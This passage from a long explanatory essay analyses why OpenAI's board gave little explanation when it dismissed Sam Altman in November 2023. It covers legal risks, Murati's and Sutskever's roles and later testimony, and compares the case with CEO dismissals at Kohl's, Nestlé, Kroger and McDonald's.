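Altman might have sued over the dismissal itself. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, and OpenAI's 2016 bylaws allowed the board to do so. But a contract can give an employee more protection, and the terms of Altman's are not public. Employment lawyers tend to prefer a short, general reason, because if an employer gives one reason and later adds others, the employee can argue that it made them up afterwards. The sums involved looked small, since Altman had no OpenAI shares to lose and Microsoft had offered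 him a job by Monday.

Investors were a more serious threat. On 20 November, venture capital firms were considering legal action if Altman did not return, according to *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023). They feared that their stakes might become worthless once he moved to Microsoft. They would have had a difficult case, because they had agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns. But the directors would have had to pay lawyers to fight it, or find an insurer who would. The state attorneys general who supervise charities can also pursue directors for wasting a nonprofit's assets.

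In a lawsuit of that kind, a detailed public statement could have helped or hurt the directors. Dated incidents would have shown that they had reasons for removing Altman, but if the account of an incident turned out to be wrong, it would have shown that they had not done the checking that the duty of care requires.

Anything specific the board said could also have been used against OpenAI in later cases, because a court can admit a party's own statements as evidence against it. If the board had written that a model was released without the required safety review, customers could have quoted that against OpenAI. So could the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which was already investigating the company over the data used to train its products. If the board had listed only some incidents, Altman's lawyers would have asked why it left out the others.

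Lightcap's memo created a problem of this sort within a day. Lightcap, a senior officer, wrote that the dismissal had nothing to do with financial or safety practices. Directors who later wanted to cite Altman's startup fund, or what he had told them about safety reviews, would have had to explain why they were contradicting him.

According to Bloomberg, Altman sought a statement clearing him of wrongdoing during the negotiations. The risk of a defamation suit also gave the directors a sound legal reason to refuse this, because he could have used the statement to argue that their announcement was false. But that risk does not explain why they turned down his offer to apologise publicly. A person who agrees to the wording of a statement generally cannot sue over it, so a text that Altman had approved would have been the safest way to give a specific explanation.

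### What silence cost

When asked whether a sentence could lead to a lawsuit, a lawyer will often say yes, because almost any criticism of a named person could. The directors also needed to know what would happen if they said nothing, which was only partly a legal question. LegalTech News argued that without a communication plan from the board, employees and investors "filled the void" with fear and doubt, while Altman and his associates took control of the story on social media. It recommended that boards consult public relations and investor relations specialists as well as lawyers before a decision of this size.

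Silence was risky even on legal grounds. It reduced a modest risk that Altman would sue for defamation, but it increased the risk of suits from everyone who would lose money if the company, valued at about $86 billion, collapsed. Those were the largest potential claims against the directors, and a collapse became more likely with each hour that the staff remained unconvinced. If the lawyers considered only the defamation risk, they gave poor advice. Recommending silence after weighing both risks would make sense only if they thought an explanation would not have kept the staff.

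The three independent directors may have been cautious because each could be sued personally, while none held shares and so none stood to gain financially from OpenAI's survival. A lawyer representing Toner personally might reasonably have told her to say as little as possible, but one representing the nonprofit should have given more weight to keeping the company together.

The directors could have been cautious and still said more, without publishing the whole memo. They could have asked their lawyers how much they could safely tell staff, and briefed Nadella under a promise of confidentiality. They had time to do this, since they had talked for weeks without a leak, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*. Whether they could also have quoted the executives who had complained depends on what the directors had promised those executives.

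### What would settle the question

TechYes (2026) reported that the court unsealed only parts of the former directors' depositions. The unreleased pages may contain questions and answers about who advised the board. In American lawsuits, a party that withholds documents as privileged normally has to list them, with dates, senders and recipients. Such a list could identify the lawyers and show whether they were in touch with the directors over the weekend of 18 and 19 November, without revealing the advice. The lawyers' engagement letters would show whether they worked for the nonprofit or for the directors personally.

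We can learn what the lawyers recommended only if someone releases the advice itself or the notes of WilmerHale's interviews with the old board. The drafts of the announcement would be especially useful. If an early draft described incidents and a lawyer removed them, legal advice would explain much of the silence. If no draft ever described any, the directors had probably already decided to say little by the time a lawyer read the announcement.

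## The executives who had complained and the chief scientist's change of side

Much of what the independent directors knew about Altman came from two people who worked for him, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever. By the morning of Monday 20 November, both had signed the letter in which employees complained that the directors had never provided written evidence. Both knew such evidence existed, because Sutskever had written a long memo for the directors and Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in it. People who defend the board's silence argue that the directors were protecting Murati and that Sutskever deserted the board.

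### How the memo came about

Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI* that Toner traced the dismissal to a conversation in which Sutskever told her he had serious concerns about Altman. In Hagey's version, which Al-Sibai summarises, Sutskever was more guarded at first. He called Toner, which he rarely did, and suggested that she talk to Murati. He told Toner about his own complaints only after Murati had described how Altman managed people.

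Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026) reports that Sutskever collected evidence for about a year before the vote. His deposition suggests that he spent the year thinking about removing Altman and gathered the evidence late. He said he had considered the removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it was not feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". It became feasible when several directors left in 2023. He then discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

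According to Al-Sibai, the independent directors told Sutskever they had worried that he was spying for Altman to test their loyalty. Given that worry, a request for screenshots would have been a check on Sutskever as well as on Altman.

Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, although Altman and Brockman were also directors. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He sent it in a self-deleting email because he worried it would leak. When Musk's lawyer asked what harm a leak would do, Sutskever called it "a generalized concern".

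Al-Sibai identifies the email as a self-destructing Gmail message, which recipients normally cannot forward or download and which disappears on a date the sender chooses. The directors could still have photographed their screens, and it is unclear whether they kept copies. But Sutskever clearly had not written the memo for them to share. He said he wanted to make them aware of Altman's conduct, and he thought they should dismiss Altman.

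### Whether it was 52 pages or 70

Sutskever's memo about Altman was 52 pages long, according to his deposition, for which the lawyers had marked it as a single exhibit. Farrow and Marantz wrote in The New Yorker of about 70 pages, probably because they were counting more than one document. Sutskever also wrote and sent the board a memo criticising Brockman, and Tech Brew says the New Yorker investigation drew on his "secret memos".

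If the Brockman memo was about 18 pages long, the two figures would match. But its length is not public, and Musk's lawyers complained at the end of the October 2025 deposition that they had never received it. The larger figure might instead include attachments or drafts. Nothing suggests that the two figures refer to rival versions of the memo about Altman.

### What came from Murati

Sutskever testified that "most or all" of the screenshots came from Murati. They included texts between Altman and Brockman, and Murati's written review of Altman. McCauley confirmed that the directors had seen screenshots about one of the safety-review complaints, as Heath reported, so they did not rely only on Sutskever's description.

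Murati's name also appears throughout the memo. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon and the Deployment Safety Board, and another "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". To publish the memo without identifying her, the directors would have had to cut the headings and most of the pictures as well as her name, and what remained would have made little sense.

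It is less clear how much Murati knew about what the material was for. Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo, but he did not definitely remember doing so. According to Reuters, he told the jury in May 2026 that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

Murati had given a different account two years earlier. After The New York Times reported in March 2024 on her part in the dismissal, she sent staff a message, which she also posted online. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved in Sam Altman's firing* (2024), she wrote that the board had asked her for feedback on Altman, that she had told the board what she had already told him, and that she had never supported its actions. She accused former directors of talking to the newspaper to make her a scapegoat.

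Some of this is well supported. Hagey also writes that Toner approached Murati, and Altman did know about many of Murati's criticisms. Field describes a list of complaints, dated 30 September 2022, that Murati had apparently given him herself. Murati wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people caused chaos, and asked Altman to bring his worries to her directly because she did not want to hear them from others.

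But an executive who is only repeating her feedback does not usually pass on texts between the chief executive and the chairman. And if Sutskever's testimony is right, Murati had been discussing Altman's removal well before it happened. This makes her 2024 statement look incomplete, though it does not prove she wanted him removed, since people can talk for months about replacing a boss and still be appalled by how someone else does it.

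### What the executives had to fear

In her 2024 interview, Toner said that the two executives who came to the board had used the phrase "psychological abuse". She said they had also told the directors that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence, and that giving him feedback was pointless because he would not change. According to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, she said these were "not casual conversations". She added that both had "since tried to minimize" what they had told the board.

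Toner did not name them there, but Murati and Sutskever fit the description. Sutskever passed screenshots from Murati to the directors. Fortune (2025), citing the journalist Karen Hao, reports very similar remarks from both, with Murati saying she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" and Sutskever saying he did not think Altman should have his finger "on the button".

Murati had a particular reason to be careful. According to Hagey, Altman brought someone from human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her for weeks, until she promised not to share certain information with the board. Mowshowitz, summarising the same account, writes that the person was the head of human resources and that Altman was responding to Murati's complaints about his management. The memo's section on "subtle retaliation" discussed Diane Yoon, a colleague who had sat in on Murati's meetings with Altman,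 so the directors had probably heard this story before they voted.

Sutskever never asked Yoon about it. Companies often bring in human resources when an executive has complained about her manager, to protect both people, so doing so isn't sinister in itself. The promise is worrying because a chief executive who makes a senior colleague agree to keep things from the board limits what the board can supervise.

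Murati's promise to Altman is the only promise of secrecy anyone has described in this affair. No director has said publicly that the board promised her anything. The directors may still have felt obliged not to name her, because Altman would then have learned that she had broken her promise.

Both executives also had shares to consider. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used secret non-disclosure agreements, backed by a threat to confiscate equity, to control what people could say. The agreements became public only in 2024. Murati and Sutskever may not have had them in mind in November 2023, but the agreements suggest that they had some reason to fear falling out with OpenAI's management.

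Murati's later statements support the idea that she could not speak freely while she worked for Altman. In March 2024, while still working for him, she called their relationship "strong and productive". By May 2026, when the jury watched her deposition, she had left to run her own company, Thinking Machines Lab. Harrison Dupré reported that when Murati was asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always". She also said he had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026).

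The contrast means that if the directors had named her in November 2023, she might well have played down in public what she had told them in private. It doesn't prove fear, since executives often speak more warmly of a current boss than of a former one.

### An interim chief executive who was also the source

On Thursday 16 November the directors gave Altman's job to Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against him, without explaining their decision to her. According to Hagey's book, in a passage quoted by Reece (2025) on his blog, they had "banked on Murati calming employees while they searched for a CEO." Their plan for the staff therefore depended on her rather than on anything they had written.

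Naming her on Friday would have ruined that plan. Employees, who were already asking Sutskever whether this was a coup, would have learned that their new chief executive had passed her predecessor's private messages to the board that appointed her. Other executives would have wondered which of their own messages she had kept. Altman might also come back, as he did, and she would then be working for him again.

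These good reasons for not naming Murati as a complainant that day were also reasons not to choose her as interim chief executive. Someone with no part in the complaints could not have been accused of plotting to get the job, and Murati could then have spoken as a witness, if she was willing. The directors eventually appointed such a person, Emmett Shear, but only after Murati had turned against them over the weekend.

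In testimony reported by Field, Toner said Murati had been "remarkably passive" and "strikingly unsupportive" that weekend. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati had apparently told the directors that she did not want the interim job unless they could "legitimize" the decision, but Toner thought Murati herself had a pivotal part in doing that.

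Murati put the blame on the directors, whose process she described in her testimony as neither trustworthy nor transparent, Robertson and colleagues reported.

Murati and Toner each have a point. Murati did not vote to remove Altman, and an executive can reasonably refuse to defend a decision that the board will not explain. But the board was hiding her own contribution, among other things, and she could have revealed that herself. Toner's complaint has a weakness too. If the directors kept quiet for Murati's sake, it is odd to fault her for not announcing what they were keeping secret, unless they had asked her to and she had declined. Neither woman is known to have described such a request.

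### Murati's messages that weekend

Murati may have been "passive" on the Friday, but she no longer was by Sunday. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, reported that at one point she was negotiating to bring Altman and Brockman back "in a different capacity". The effort failed, but such an arrangement would have suited someone who believed her own complaints about Altman and still did not want to lose him.

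Murati's 78 texts with Altman, which began early on Sunday evening, show her acting as his ally. When he asked which way things were going, she answered "directionally very bad". He asked to join the directors' meeting, and she told him they did not want him there. She said they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and she called Shear a "rando twitch guy". She hoped Nadella could "help undo this". She had already rehired Altman by then, and she told him that D'Angelo knew.

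Murati was also texting Microsoft executives. She told Nadella that she was not putting her name on something, apparently the board's Sunday memo defending the dismissal. Early on Monday she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that "we" were close to getting the board to resign. Scott asked whether it was for real this time, and she replied that it seemed so because Sutskever had signed the petition. Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and Musk.

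In the same exchange, Murati told Altman that the directors had explained all their reasons to her. Field dates this part of the conversation to around 2.30 on Monday morning. But Fortune reports that staff learned of Shear's appointment late on Sunday, so the exhibit may show East Coast time, which would make it 11.30 on Sunday night in San Francisco. Either way, Murati got the full explanation about three days after the directors had asked her to lead the company, when she was already trying to get Altman back.

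When Altman asked her whether it was time to send the directors the employee letter, she replied that it "wouldn't matter". The directors did not care if everyone quit, she wrote, and just did not want his "hand on agi". Her summary was hurried and she disagreed with the directors, but it was blunter than anything they had told employees. It suggests that they privately connected their distrust of Altman to the technology he would control. According to Semafor, some directors had similarly read the memos as proof that a man entrusted with "the future of humanity" could not be trusted.

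### Sutskever from Friday to Monday

Sutskever was the board's main spokesman for three days, though he "generally shies away from the media spotlight" (Fortune, 2023). He told Altman of his removal on Friday and then defended the decision to employees as the board's duty to its mission. On Sunday he reportedly gave staff two vague examples of Altman's conduct. Late that night he told them Altman was not returning and signed the memo standing by the dismissal.

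By Monday morning Sutskever had signed the letter telling the board to resign. He also said publicly that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions". He had still been defending the decision to remove Altman only hours earlier.

The directors had shown signs of disagreement before then. In his deposition, Sutskever described a call that weekend, probably on the Saturday, in which Toner told the other directors about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He did not know which side had approached the other. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", especially Toner. They spoke to Anthropic's leaders, who raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

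This account is one participant's memory, given nearly two years later in answer to questions from OpenAI's lawyer. If it is accurate, Sutskever had learned by the end of the weekend that his colleagues were more willing than he was to see OpenAI stop existing as a separate company. Toner's answer to the executives, that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, gave him another reason to think this.

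### Why he changed sides

His own explanation has stayed the same since his deposition. According to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, he told the jury that "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed."

The executives had been making that argument all weekend, so it does not by itself explain why Sutskever accepted it on Monday. Microsoft's offer may explain the timing, though he has not said that it changed his mind. He testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to take in Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI staff, Reuters reported. Nadella announced the plan before the American markets opened on Monday. Until then, employees who threatened to leave had to find somewhere to go. With a new Microsoft subsidiary ready to hire all of them, the collapse that the executives had predicted could happen within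 days.

Sutskever also had about $4 billion at stake, going by a text from Lightcap that Heath reports. Lightcap estimated that paying OpenAI's employees for their shares if they moved to Microsoft would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares, or $29 billion with them. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday he was not concerned about losing his stake. His lawyer stopped him from saying what he had thought it was worth, so nobody could test that answer properly.

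Sutskever probably considered what OpenAI's collapse would do to his $4 billion stake. But he already owned the shares on Thursday, when he voted for a step that was bound to unsettle investors. The dangers to his money and to OpenAI appeared together, so an outsider cannot tell how much each one influenced him.

Sutskever did not take back what he had written about Altman. In 2025 he confirmed that he had believed the charge of a "consistent pattern of lying" at the time. In May 2026, when he valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, he told the jury that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal". He had little financial reason to criticise the chief executive of a company preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes this part of his testimony easier to believe.

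His one qualification concerned how he had gathered the evidence. He said in the deposition that second-hand knowledge can be very useful, but that it is "an invitation for further investigation".

Employees could not have known any of this in November 2023. They saw Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, say he regretted it, and many probably assumed he no longer believed the accusations. He could have written that he stood by his concerns but thought acting on them had become too damaging. That would have helped the remaining directors, but it might have made working with Altman harder for him afterwards.

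Sutskever had also misjudged the staff. He denied Hagey's claim that he had expected them to cheer, but he had expected no strong feelings. When the lawyer asked why, he answered only, "That's what I thought." He may have assumed that other employees shared Murati's views, since she was the colleague he had talked to about removing Altman. Most of OpenAI's 770 employees had never had a bad one-to-one meeting with Altman, and knew him mainly as the man who had made the company a success.

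### What the timing rules out

Sutskever changed sides on Monday 20 November, so his change cannot explain why the directors put no examples in writing on the 17th, 18th or 19th. During those three days he voted with them, signed their statements and answered questions for them. If the four had wanted to publish part of his memo, he could have vouched for it.

No director has said that doubts about Sutskever kept the board from explaining itself, and the board trusted him enough to let him dismiss Altman and then face the staff. A defender of the board could still argue that the directors saw his reversal coming and so hesitated to build a public case on his work. They had once suspected him of spying for Altman, and over the weekend he disagreed with them about Anthropic and about whether OpenAI had to survive.

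From Monday, Sutskever's reversal made an explanation harder. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still three of the four directors, so they could have approved a statement at a meeting, though under the 2016 bylaws they could no longer do so by written consent. Losing the support of both the memo's author and the source of its screenshots that morning was a larger problem, because anyone reading the memo that day would have asked why those two people wanted the board to resign.

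The need to protect Murati, by contrast, declined. It was strongest from Thursday to Sunday, when exposing her would have discredited her as the new chief executive. It weakened on Sunday night, when the board replaced her, and again on Monday, when she put her name first on the employee letter. After that the directors were keeping a secret for someone who was trying to remove them. They may have thought they still owed her confidentiality as a source, even though she had changed her mind.

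Together, the two reasons explain why the board withheld Murati's and Sutskever's evidence for all five days, though neither reason does so alone. They don't explain why the directors also withheld what they knew first-hand, such as how they had learned of ChatGPT's launch.

### Consent, anonymity and an outside investigator

The simplest step would have been to ask Murati, before the vote, whether she would tell employees what she had told the directors. This would have added little to the risk that Altman would find out, which is the usual objection to asking more people. She had already given the directors screenshots and, by Sutskever's account, had long discussed removing Altman. She also learned of the decision on Thursday night, and Altman still heard nothing until the call at noon on Friday.

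She might well have refused, as she later refused to put her name to the Sunday memo. But the directors, who were relying on her to calm the staff, would then have learned beforehand that she would not defend their decision, and they could have delayed the vote or chosen someone else.

Even with the names left out, Altman would have known at once which executive had reported many of the conversations in the memo, because he had taken part in them. Anonymity could have protected Murati from her colleagues' anger, but not from his. It would also have made the complaints much weaker, as it seems to have done with the two examples Sutskever gave employees on Sunday.

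The directors could have said that senior executives had brought them documented complaints, without describing the incidents. That would have been true, and it would have been news to the staff, who were hearing from Lightcap that the whole management team had been taken by surprise. But the management team was small. Employees would have asked each executive in turn, and Murati would have had to admit her part, deny it or refuse to answer, while trying to run the company.

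Sutskever did not need anyone's permission to talk about his own dealings with Altman. On Friday he could have told employees about the conflicting things Altman had said to him and to Jakub Pachocki, leaving out Pachocki's name if necessary.

An outside investigator would have dealt with more of these problems at once. A law firm could have interviewed Murati, Kwon, Yoon and Lightcap in confidence, checked the second-hand claims, heard Altman's answers, and then reported its findings without naming its sources. WilmerHale later worked in much this way. Its interviewees included OpenAI executives and the old board's advisers, according to Taylor and Summers in The Economist.

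Interviews before the vote would have alerted Altman. But the directors could have announced an investigation on 17 November, with the dismissal or instead of it, and promised to publish the results. They could then have answered employees who asked for evidence over the weekend without exposing anyone, and would have had a reason to say little in the meantime.

Some employees would have signed the letter anyway, and an investigator's conclusions might have been as short on detail as WilmerHale's published summary. An inquiry might have found that Altman could answer some of the complaints well. The directors won an independent investigation four days later, but by then three of the four were leaving the board, and their successors decided what to publish.

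## How other boards have explained dismissing a chief executive

OpenAI's directors said more about why they were removing Altman than companies usually do in such announcements. Most boards give no reason that reflects badly on a departing chief executive, and many never admit that they forced the executive out. But when Kohl's, Nestlé and Kroger accused their chief executives of misconduct in 2025, each board cited an investigation, and two of the three said what the executive had done.

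### What a listed company must disclose

When a chief executive leaves a publicly traded American company, the company has four business days to report the departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, on Form 8-K. The company must give the date of the departure but does not have to give a reason.

When the SEC rewrote Form 8-K in 2004, it planned to make companies give a reason for an officer's departure. Commenters objected that a company might have to reveal an officer's illness, or that an officer who had left for some other reason might sue for defamation. The SEC agreed and dropped the requirement. Its decision lends some support to the OpenAI directors' silence, but the SEC was deciding only what companies must disclose, and a board may be wise to disclose more.

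A stricter rule covers directors. If a board removes a director for cause, the company must briefly describe the circumstances, show him the text and publish any letter he sends in reply. *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023) explains both rules. WilmerHale, the law firm that later investigated Altman's removal, published the guide for clients two days before he was removed. The guide also describes a 2007 SEC case against Hewlett-Packard, which had reported a director's resignation under the looser rule although he had quarrelled with the board over an internal investigation.

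Altman was a director as well as chief executive. If OpenAI had been a listed company and had removed him from the board for cause, it would have had to publish his answer alongside its own account. The directors could have avoided this by removing him without cause, as the 2016 bylaws allowed. Even this stricter disclosure rule does not specify how detailed the company's account must be, as the research firm exechange points out in *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025).

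These rules did not apply to OpenAI, because it was a private company. If they had, its announcement of 17 November would easily have met the rule for officers.

### Four dismissals for misconduct

The department-store chain Kohl's gave the most specific account. On 1 May 2025 it dismissed Ashley Buchanan "for cause"; he had been chief executive since January. Kohl's (2025) wrote that outside lawyers, supervised by the board's audit committee, had found that he directed the company into "vendor transactions that involved undisclosed conflicts of interest". The announcement did not identify the supplier or the conflict, and Fortune reported that Kohl's declined to provide more details.

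Retail TouchPoints' *Kohl’s CEO Ousted for Questionable Vendor Transaction* (2025) gave more details of the conflict of interest the next day. According to Chain Drug Review's *Kohl's fires CEO Ashley Buchanan*, Buchanan had failed to disclose his ties to a person behind a supplier with multimillion-dollar contracts. He forfeited his share awards and a $2.5 million signing bonus.

Nestlé, the Swiss food company, also named the offence. On 1 September 2025 it dismissed Laurent Freixe, who had been chief executive for a year, over "an undisclosed romantic relationship with a direct subordinate" that broke its code of conduct. The chairman and the lead independent director had overseen an investigation, according to eNCA's *Nestle sacks CEO over office relationship*, which quotes the company's statement. Nestlé did not name the subordinate.

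Fortune (2025) wrote a week later that Nestlé's dismissal of Freixe had "seemed like such a clean break". By then, according to The Grocer, the Financial Times had reported that Nestlé first investigated the relationship the year before, after complaints through its internal system. Nestlé had made clear what Freixe did, but people were left asking what the company had known and when.

Kroger's announcement is the closest to OpenAI's. On 3 March 2025, the largest American supermarket chain announced that Rodney McMullen, its chairman and chief executive, had resigned over personal conduct that was "inconsistent with Kroger's Policy on Business Ethics". Kroger (2025) did not describe the conduct, and Michigan Public (2025) noted how little detail the company had shared. The directors had learned of the matter on 21 February and immediately hired outside lawyers to investigate under a special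 committee of the board. The investigation took only ten days.

Kroger's shares fell by more than 3.5%, according to Idaho Business Review's *Kroger Chairman and CEO resigns following investigation into personal conduct*. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the missing detail, because Kroger had also lost its chief executive and published sales and profit guidance in the same release. Graffin, Carpenter and Boivie (2011) found that boards release other significant news alongside the choice of a new chief executive more often than chance would explain, and called the practice "strategic noise".

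The fourth case shows how a specific explanation can turn out to be incomplete. McDonald's dismissed Stephen Easterbrook in November 2019 for poor judgment and an inappropriate relationship with an employee, according to the SEC (2023). The company treated the dismissal as "without cause", which let him keep shares and options he would otherwise have lost, under an agreement worth more than $40 million. In July 2020 it discovered that he had hidden improper relationships with other employees from its first internal investigation.

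McDonald's eventually recovered the money. In January 2023 the SEC fined Easterbrook $400,000 and barred him from running a public company for five years. It also charged McDonald's over its proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before they vote, and not for publishing an incomplete reason. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges McDonald’s and Former CEO in Connection With Disclosures* (2023) explains that McDonald's had not told shareholders it used its own discretion in classing the dismissal as without cause. The SEC did not fine the company, which had cooperated.

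McDonald's first explanation for dismissing Easterbrook was true but incomplete, and later discoveries made him look worse. OpenAI's directors could have taken this as a warning, since they had not checked much of the Sutskever memo. But their greater danger was publishing an account of an incident that turned out to be false.

### How often boards give a reason

All four of these boards alleged misconduct, which is unusual. LegalTech News noted, when it discussed OpenAI, that many executives lose their jobs without the public ever hearing of it.

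David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts, who study corporate governance at Stanford and Yale, examined 1,399 chief executives' departures from American listed companies between 2017 and 2021 in *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). They used exechange's "Push-out Score", which rates departures from 0 to 10 based on signs that they were forced, such as short notice, a poor share price or an unconvincing reason. According to Board Agenda (2022), 29% of the departures scored 8 or more and were probably forced, 23% scored 2 or less and were probably voluntary, and 48% fell in between. Companies most often wrote that the chief executive had "retired". Only words such as "terminated" or "removed" reliably indicated a dismissal.

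Estimates of how many companies give no reason for a departure differ widely. exechange, which had collected 2,705 departures by the end of 2025, puts the figure at 30.8%, while Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures* puts it at 69% for 2018. Audit Analytics counted only SEC filings, which can give only the name and date, whereas exechange looked at announcements, which tend to be longer. Fewer than 1% of the filings Audit Analytics examined described an executive as dismissed for cause.

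These counts also do not measure how often the stated reason was the real one, which outsiders seldom learn. The available evidence is indirect. Chief executives who left "to pursue other opportunities" had an average Push-out Score of 7.6, so exechange suspects that many of them had little choice.

Departures over alleged misconduct make a fairer comparison with OpenAI, and exechange found 44 of them in those nine years. In 14, the company mentioned only an unspecified breach of its standards, and in another four it cited an "employee matter" that it did not explain. So about two in five of these companies were as vague as Kroger. The numbers are small, and they depend on how one commercial firm sorted the cases. OpenAI's announcement might even be among the more informative ones, because "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" at least identifies a type of conduct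 and the people it affected.

### How investors respond to vague announcements

Investors seem to dislike unexplained dismissals. *CEO Turnovers* (2021) examined 187 forced departures from American listed companies between 2003 and 2012 and found no clear reason in news reports for 72 of them. After adjusting for market movements, share prices in those 72 cases did about 5 percentage points worse over the five days around the announcement than in the other 115.

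This finding supports critics of OpenAI's board less than it appears to. The researchers counted a reason as clear even if it came from a journalist's unofficial source, so they measured what investors had heard rather than what the board had published. When they controlled for other differences between the companies, the effect was statistically significant in only one of two tests. The benefit of openness was also clearest when the board blamed poor performance, which shows investors that it is dealing with a problem they can already see.

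OpenAI's directors were in a harder position because they were dismissing a successful chief executive. In the same study, investors reacted about 4 points worse when a company had been beating the market before the dismissal. OpenAI was not publicly traded, but its annual revenue had reportedly passed $1.6 billion, and outsiders could not see a problem that would explain the dismissal.

Another study suggests that admitting to a dismissal can hurt a company's share price. *Voluntary or Forced CEO Turnover?* (John, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,419 announcements of chief executives' departures and found that share prices tended to fall after forced ones, especially where investors knew little about the company. Such companies often presented forced departures as voluntary, and their shares then fell less. An earlier version, *CEO Turnover Announcements and Information Frictions* (2019),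 suggests this may be because investors who cannot see inside a company treat a dismissal as news that it was doing worse than they had thought.

Although OpenAI was hard for outsiders to assess, these findings support hiding a dismissal, which its directors could have done only if Altman had agreed to pretend he was leaving by choice. Instead, they accused him publicly. The earlier version of the study also left out 110 departures in which the company named an interim chief executive, as OpenAI did, because investors seem to treat those differently.

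All of this research is about share prices and did not follow employees, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's staff would have responded to a fuller statement. A shareholder who distrusts an announcement can sell within minutes, while an employee has to find another job and may care more about the dismissed executive.

### What was different at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had no outside investigation to support their decision. Kroger's customers and staff did not learn what McMullen had done, but they knew that independent lawyers had investigated it and that he had broken a written policy. In OpenAI's case, people had only the word of four directors. Lawyers could not have examined years of Altman's dealings with the board in ten days. They might have had time to check two or three incidents, such as what the safety committee had actually approved, if they could have done so without alerting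 him.

The other boards also had less to explain. A board can describe an undisclosed relationship or a conflict of interest in one sentence, and readers know at once why a company might object to it. OpenAI's directors were acting on a pattern of behavior, which takes longer to explain.

Kohl's and Kroger both said that their chief executives' misconduct was unrelated to the company's financial reporting or performance and involved no other staff. A board can offer this reassurance without revealing anything about the offence. OpenAI's directors did not offer it, and employees had to wait a day to hear it from Lightcap, who wanted the decision reversed.

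The choice of successor mattered too. Kohl's named its board chairman as interim chief executive, and Kroger named its lead director. Both men had served on the board that handled the matter, so they could answer questions about it and had reason to defend the outcome. Murati was not on OpenAI's board and took over without knowing why it had removed Altman.

OpenAI's staff also had far more power than employees usually do. Very few of Kroger's nearly 420,000 workers could have followed McMullen to another company, whereas OpenAI's much smaller staff could all have gone to Microsoft with Altman. They had more reason to be loyal, too, since Altman had helped to found the company, while Buchanan had run Kohl's for about four months and Freixe had run Nestlé for a year. A vague announcement lowered Kroger's share price by a few per cent at most, but at OpenAI it helped to put the whole company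 at risk.

The timing also hurt the directors. Although companies often publish bad news on a Friday so that fewer people notice it, LegalTech News pointed out that the Friday of Altman's removal was a slow news day just before a holiday week, so OpenAI had the public's attention for days.

### A fuller statement the board might have made

The following text is an illustration written for comparison with the real announcement. Nobody is known to have proposed it in 2023. It combines the other boards' methods with facts that OpenAI's directors knew first-hand.

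> The board has removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. On several occasions he gave directors incomplete or inaccurate information about the company. For example, he did not tell us that ChatGPT was about to launch, or that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Our reasons did not include a problem with OpenAI's finances or a danger in any of its products. No outside lawyer has yet investigated these matters. We are appointing a law firm to do so and to hear Mr Altman's answers, and we will publish its findings.

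This statement is about 95 words long, less than a quarter of the length of the real announcement, and does not depend on Murati or Sutskever. The undisclosed fund resembles the conflict of interest that Kohl's named. Its fourth sentence copies the reassurance that Kohl's and Kroger gave. The directors could have signed the statement honestly, given what WilmerHale later found about their reasons.

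The promise of an investigation is the weakest part, because the other boards investigated first. But the promise would have let OpenAI's board correct its account later, as McDonald's had to, without seeming to have hidden anything.

Altman could have answered both examples. Employees might still have signed the letter, but they could not have complained in it that the board had never given them written evidence.

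## How others came to tell the story, and whether that decided the outcome

For a few hours on Friday 17 November 2023, the board's 45 words were the only public account of why Altman was leaving. Greg Brockman published a longer account that night. By Monday people were blaming a coup, a quarrel over safety or a director's rival business, and the directors had supplied hardly any of these explanations. Mowshowitz later wrote that the two sides fought the battle "largely through control of the public narrative". The directors barely tried to shape that narrative, and many people have concluded that this is why they lost.

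### What Brockman and Altman posted on Friday

The announcement said Brockman would stay at the company. He resigned within hours, posting on X (formerly Twitter) a message to employees that read "based on today's news, i quit". Later that evening he posted his timed account of the two video calls. O'Brien (2023) quoted both posts in an Associated Press article, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. The phrase "going rogue" appears only in the headline. Brockman's strongest quoted words in the article are that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened".

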